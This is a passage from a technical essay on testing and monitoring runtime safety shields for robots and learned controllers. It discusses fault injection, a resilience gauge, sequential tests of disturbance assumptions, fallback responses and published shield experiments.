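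The tester can also inject bad proposals instead of waiting for the policy to make them. In its driving tests, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) records the learned driver's actions on a clear road and replays them with obstacles present, as if the driver had failed to see them. Every safety architecture faces the same faulty actions, so differences in outcome come from the architectures. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) injects faults near checkpoint decisions, the borders of restricted zones and points where the mission budget is tight, which are the driving equivalents of cells beside the pit.

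Tests should also combine faults. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that one failure in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the permission for an action and the fallback. A tester who breaks the position sensor while the shield is active, but not while the fallback is running, would miss the effect on the fallback.

The number of violations alone is a poor measure, because a robot that never moves may have none. *When World Models Lie* (2026) separates runs into successes, failures and runs that neither succeed nor fail. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) also calls for measuring response latency, false alarms, safety margins and the success rate of recoveries. If 300 independent runs of one test produce no violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is about 1%, but only for disturbances like those injected. The proof already establishes the tolerance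 number for the graph, so testing is needed to find out whether the machine behaves like the graph.

### The current resilience as a live gauge

The shield looks up the robot's resilience, r(v), at every step, so it can also display the value to an operator. With a reserve shield, the policy may choose to give up resilience above K, so the useful value to display is the protected part, g(v) = min(K, r(v)). If the graph is right, only disturbances lower g, each by at most one, as the proof for that shield showed.

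| Where the robot arrives | Change in g | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Where the approved move leads | None, or a rise | Normal operation |
| At the end of a listed disturbance edge | A fall of at most one | One disturbance |
| Where the approved move leads | A fall | The table or the shield's check is faulty |
| Anywhere | A fall of two or more in one step | The graph, the table or a reading is wrong |
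| Where no listed edge leads | Any | The graph is incomplete, or a reading is wrong |

The shield has to check both how far the gauge falls and whether the graph has an edge for the move. With K = 3, a gust that throws the robot from cell 5 to cell 3 leaves the gauge at 3, so checking only the fall would miss it, even though the graph contains no such gust. The next such gust might hit the robot on cell 2. The shield must also read the gauge at every step, because two ordinary gusts between readings look like one large one.

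A strict check can be unusable if the model is crude. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a shield that was meant to act only while a monitor found that each transition fit the model. The simulated car differed so much from the model that the monitor would have switched the shield off in most of the state space. The designers relaxed the monitor to check only whether the car was in a safe region. This kept the shield running, but the relaxed check cannot detect an unlisted transition between two safe states. For a tolerance claim, constant alarms would be a reason to rebuild the graph rather than relax the monitor.

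The gauge also can't detect that gusts have started to cluster, since every gust in a burst may follow a listed edge. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) treats this kind of problem as a sequential hypothesis test, in which a monitor keeps checking whether the data still fit the model. A simple version for gusts compares a 50% chance of a second gust with the assumed 1%. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1 and changes only at steps that follow a gust. It multiplies the score by 0.5/0.01 = 50 if another gust comes, and by 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505, if not.

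If gusts are independent and their rate is at most 1%, the expected score never exceeds 1. The score then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, however long the robot runs. Three gusts in a row raise a fresh score to 2,500, so a robot that started on cell 5 is on cell 2 when the alarm sounds. Isolated gusts lower the score, so a practical monitor would restart the score periodically and allow for the extra false alarms this causes.

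The test accepts any rate up to 1%. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* explains why this matters: a single model learned from finite data is almost certainly wrong in some detail, so a monitor that tests only that model should nearly always raise an alarm. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) also limits false alarms over an entire run, for a learned function that is supposed to certify safety. It assumes disturbances are independent, so a burst would undermine its statistics too.

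### What to do when the gauge is wrong

A low reading calls for a different response from an impossible one. If listed gusts have pushed the robot to cell 1, the graph may still be correct, so the system should suspend the task and let the strategy take the robot back to a cell with more reserve. The reading also sets a deadline for the response. At a value of 2, two more disturbances can be fatal, so the response has to take effect before the second.

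After a reading that the model rules out, the shield's table no longer justifies the next move. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general point that a fallback's guarantee cannot depend on the premise whose failure triggered it. Another strategy from the same graph is therefore unsuitable, but a brake that locks the wheels may be suitable if it holds in any wind the robot could meet. A machine that can't stop safely, such as a drone in flight, needs a backup controller tested under wider assumptions.

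The designer must then decide how far to generalise from the event. Suppose a gust pushes the robot from cell 5 to cell 2. Adding only the edge 5→2 lowers the resilience of cell 5 to 3 and leaves cell 4 at 4, so by the new table the robot should move closer to the pit. If three-cell gusts can occur anywhere, cells 1 to 3 have resilience 1 and cells 4 and 5 have resilience 2, so no cell supports a reserve of K = 3. Until the designer knows what caused the gust, the table that assumes gusts anywhere is safer, and the robot should not resume a task that requires surviving two gusts.

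None of this helps if the first unlisted event is fatal. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* warns that periodic monitoring can't protect an assumption that can fail arbitrarily fast before an irreversible action. It also recommends that a monitor distinguish violated conditions from those whose status is unknown. A stale or missing position reading should therefore make the gauge show "unknown" instead of the last value.

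*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes that designers write down, for each assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. It also treats frequent interventions by a safety filter as a possible sign of shrinking margins, even when no single event counts as a failure. A shielded robot's intervention rate should therefore be shown alongside its tolerance number.

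### Experiments with wrong models and injected faults

Published tests from 2025 and 2026 compare controllers with and without shields or related safety filters. None of the tests described here injects a fixed number of disturbances and compares the result with a computed resilience value, so they are evidence only about shields in general.

In the first, the environment changes after training. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* trains an agent in a small grid world and then blocks four cells on its route. The paper reports that the unshielded agent collides with the new obstacle. A conventional shield, which replaces dangerous moves with a stop, keeps the agent safe but leaves it stuck forever. A shield that looks one step further ahead finds another route, with paths about 6% longer than optimal on average. In a second grid, a gate stays closed until the third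 step. The unshielded agent hits the gate, while the agent with the conventional shield waits and then takes the shortest path. Both shields can detect the new obstacles, so these tests cover cases where the policy is outdated but not cases where the shield's map is wrong.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) tests a simulated four-legged robot on flat and uneven ground, with random action errors and sudden pushes at increasing rates. The shield uses a neural network to predict whether the robot will fall within a short period. The robot completes more runs with this shield than with an unshielded policy or a simpler learned shield, and the gap to the unshielded policy is wider on uneven ground.

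In one run on uneven ground with strong pushes, a variant that relies on the simulator's nominal model predicts a drop in the safety score to about 0.5 between steps 175 and 190, while the score for the state the robot actually reaches stays close to 1. This mismatch causes the shield to make unnecessary corrections. The network that learns directly from states and actions handles pushes better, but the variant with the nominal model does better when action errors are very frequent. Ju and colleagues also find that predicting 25 steps (half a second) ahead works better than predicting 50, because the longer prediction is harder to learn and makes the shield too cautious.

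A badly matched filter can be worse than none. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) compares a filter trained only in advance with one that keeps adapting to the current policy and environment. The table shows the percentage of safe runs.

| Task | No filter | Filter trained in advance | Filter that keeps adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
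| Transporting | 57.8 | 18.2 | 80.2 |
| Gathering | 45.5 | 27.3 | 63.6 |

The three results for gathering are all multiples of one eleventh, so they may come from few runs. Still, the loss of almost 40 points in transporting is large, and a test that compared only the two filters would not have shown it.

Tests with an exact model give an idea of what a good filter can achieve. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tests a filter that checks the actions of robot policies in an exact simulator. The filter raises safety by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across eight combinations of policy and benchmark. In one set of 210 paired runs, it raises safety from 65.7% to 91.4% by making 55 unsafe runs safe and one safe run unsafe. Reporting both counts is good practice because readers can't tell from an average that the filter made a safe run unsafe. The paper also adds random errors to the object positions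 that the filter reads, which is a simple way to vary mismatch in controlled amounts.

If the graph is known, a shield can learn the probabilities with little loss of safety. The experiments in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* cover 21 configurations with 100 runs each. In most environments, the shield that learns the probabilities allows about as many violations as one given the true probabilities from the start.

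In the real-robot tests of *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), robots without a filter are in an unsafe state 56% of the time, and every run contains a violation. With the paper's filter, there are no violations. This filter keeps the robot on its planned path, and in a sorting task its success rate is 37% higher than that of a filter based on a control barrier function. The barrier-function filter often pushes the robot into situations that its policy has not learned to handle, so testers should measure task success as well as safety.

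*Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026) describes learned control of a simulated village power supply with a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel generators. Before each action, one of the shields simulates nine minutes in which demand rises and wind falls at the fastest rates on record. Over 100 test days, the shielded agents never let supply fall below demand, while several unshielded ones did. The learned policy also used 24% less fuel than the industry's usual rules, with similar battery wear. But the shield's model received exact states, so the tests don't cover sensor or model errors. Even if the days were independent, 100 days without a shortage would only show, at 95% confidence, that the chance of a shortage is below about 3% per day.

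### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor who is told that a robot tolerates four disturbances should ask for:

- The graph, the rule, and the evidence that every real transition has a counterpart in the graph. This includes how sensor readings map to vertices, how long a step lasts, and which effects of an action the graph leaves out.
- The list of disturbance edges, with the largest event that each one covers. The assessor should check whether missed interventions, late messages and simultaneous faults are on it.
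- The starting vertex, its resilience, and the lowest resilience the shield lets the policy choose. A robot that starts with 5 under a shield with K = 2 is sure to survive only one disturbance.
- The length of the mission and the evidence on how often disturbances occur and whether they cluster. If the designer quotes an average lifetime, the assessor should ask how one burst would change it.
- The results of injection tests, including tests that should break the rule and runs without the shield.
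- The response once the tolerance is used up or the gauge shows an impossible value: who or what acts, how quickly, and why the fallback works when the graph is wrong.

*Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes guarantees that are formal under an abstraction, robust under bounded disturbances, or empirical on hardware, and warns against giving them the same unqualified safety label. A resilience value is a guarantee of the first kind. If the designer has only the number and a successful demonstration, the assessor should treat the number as a property of the graph that has not yet been established for the machine.
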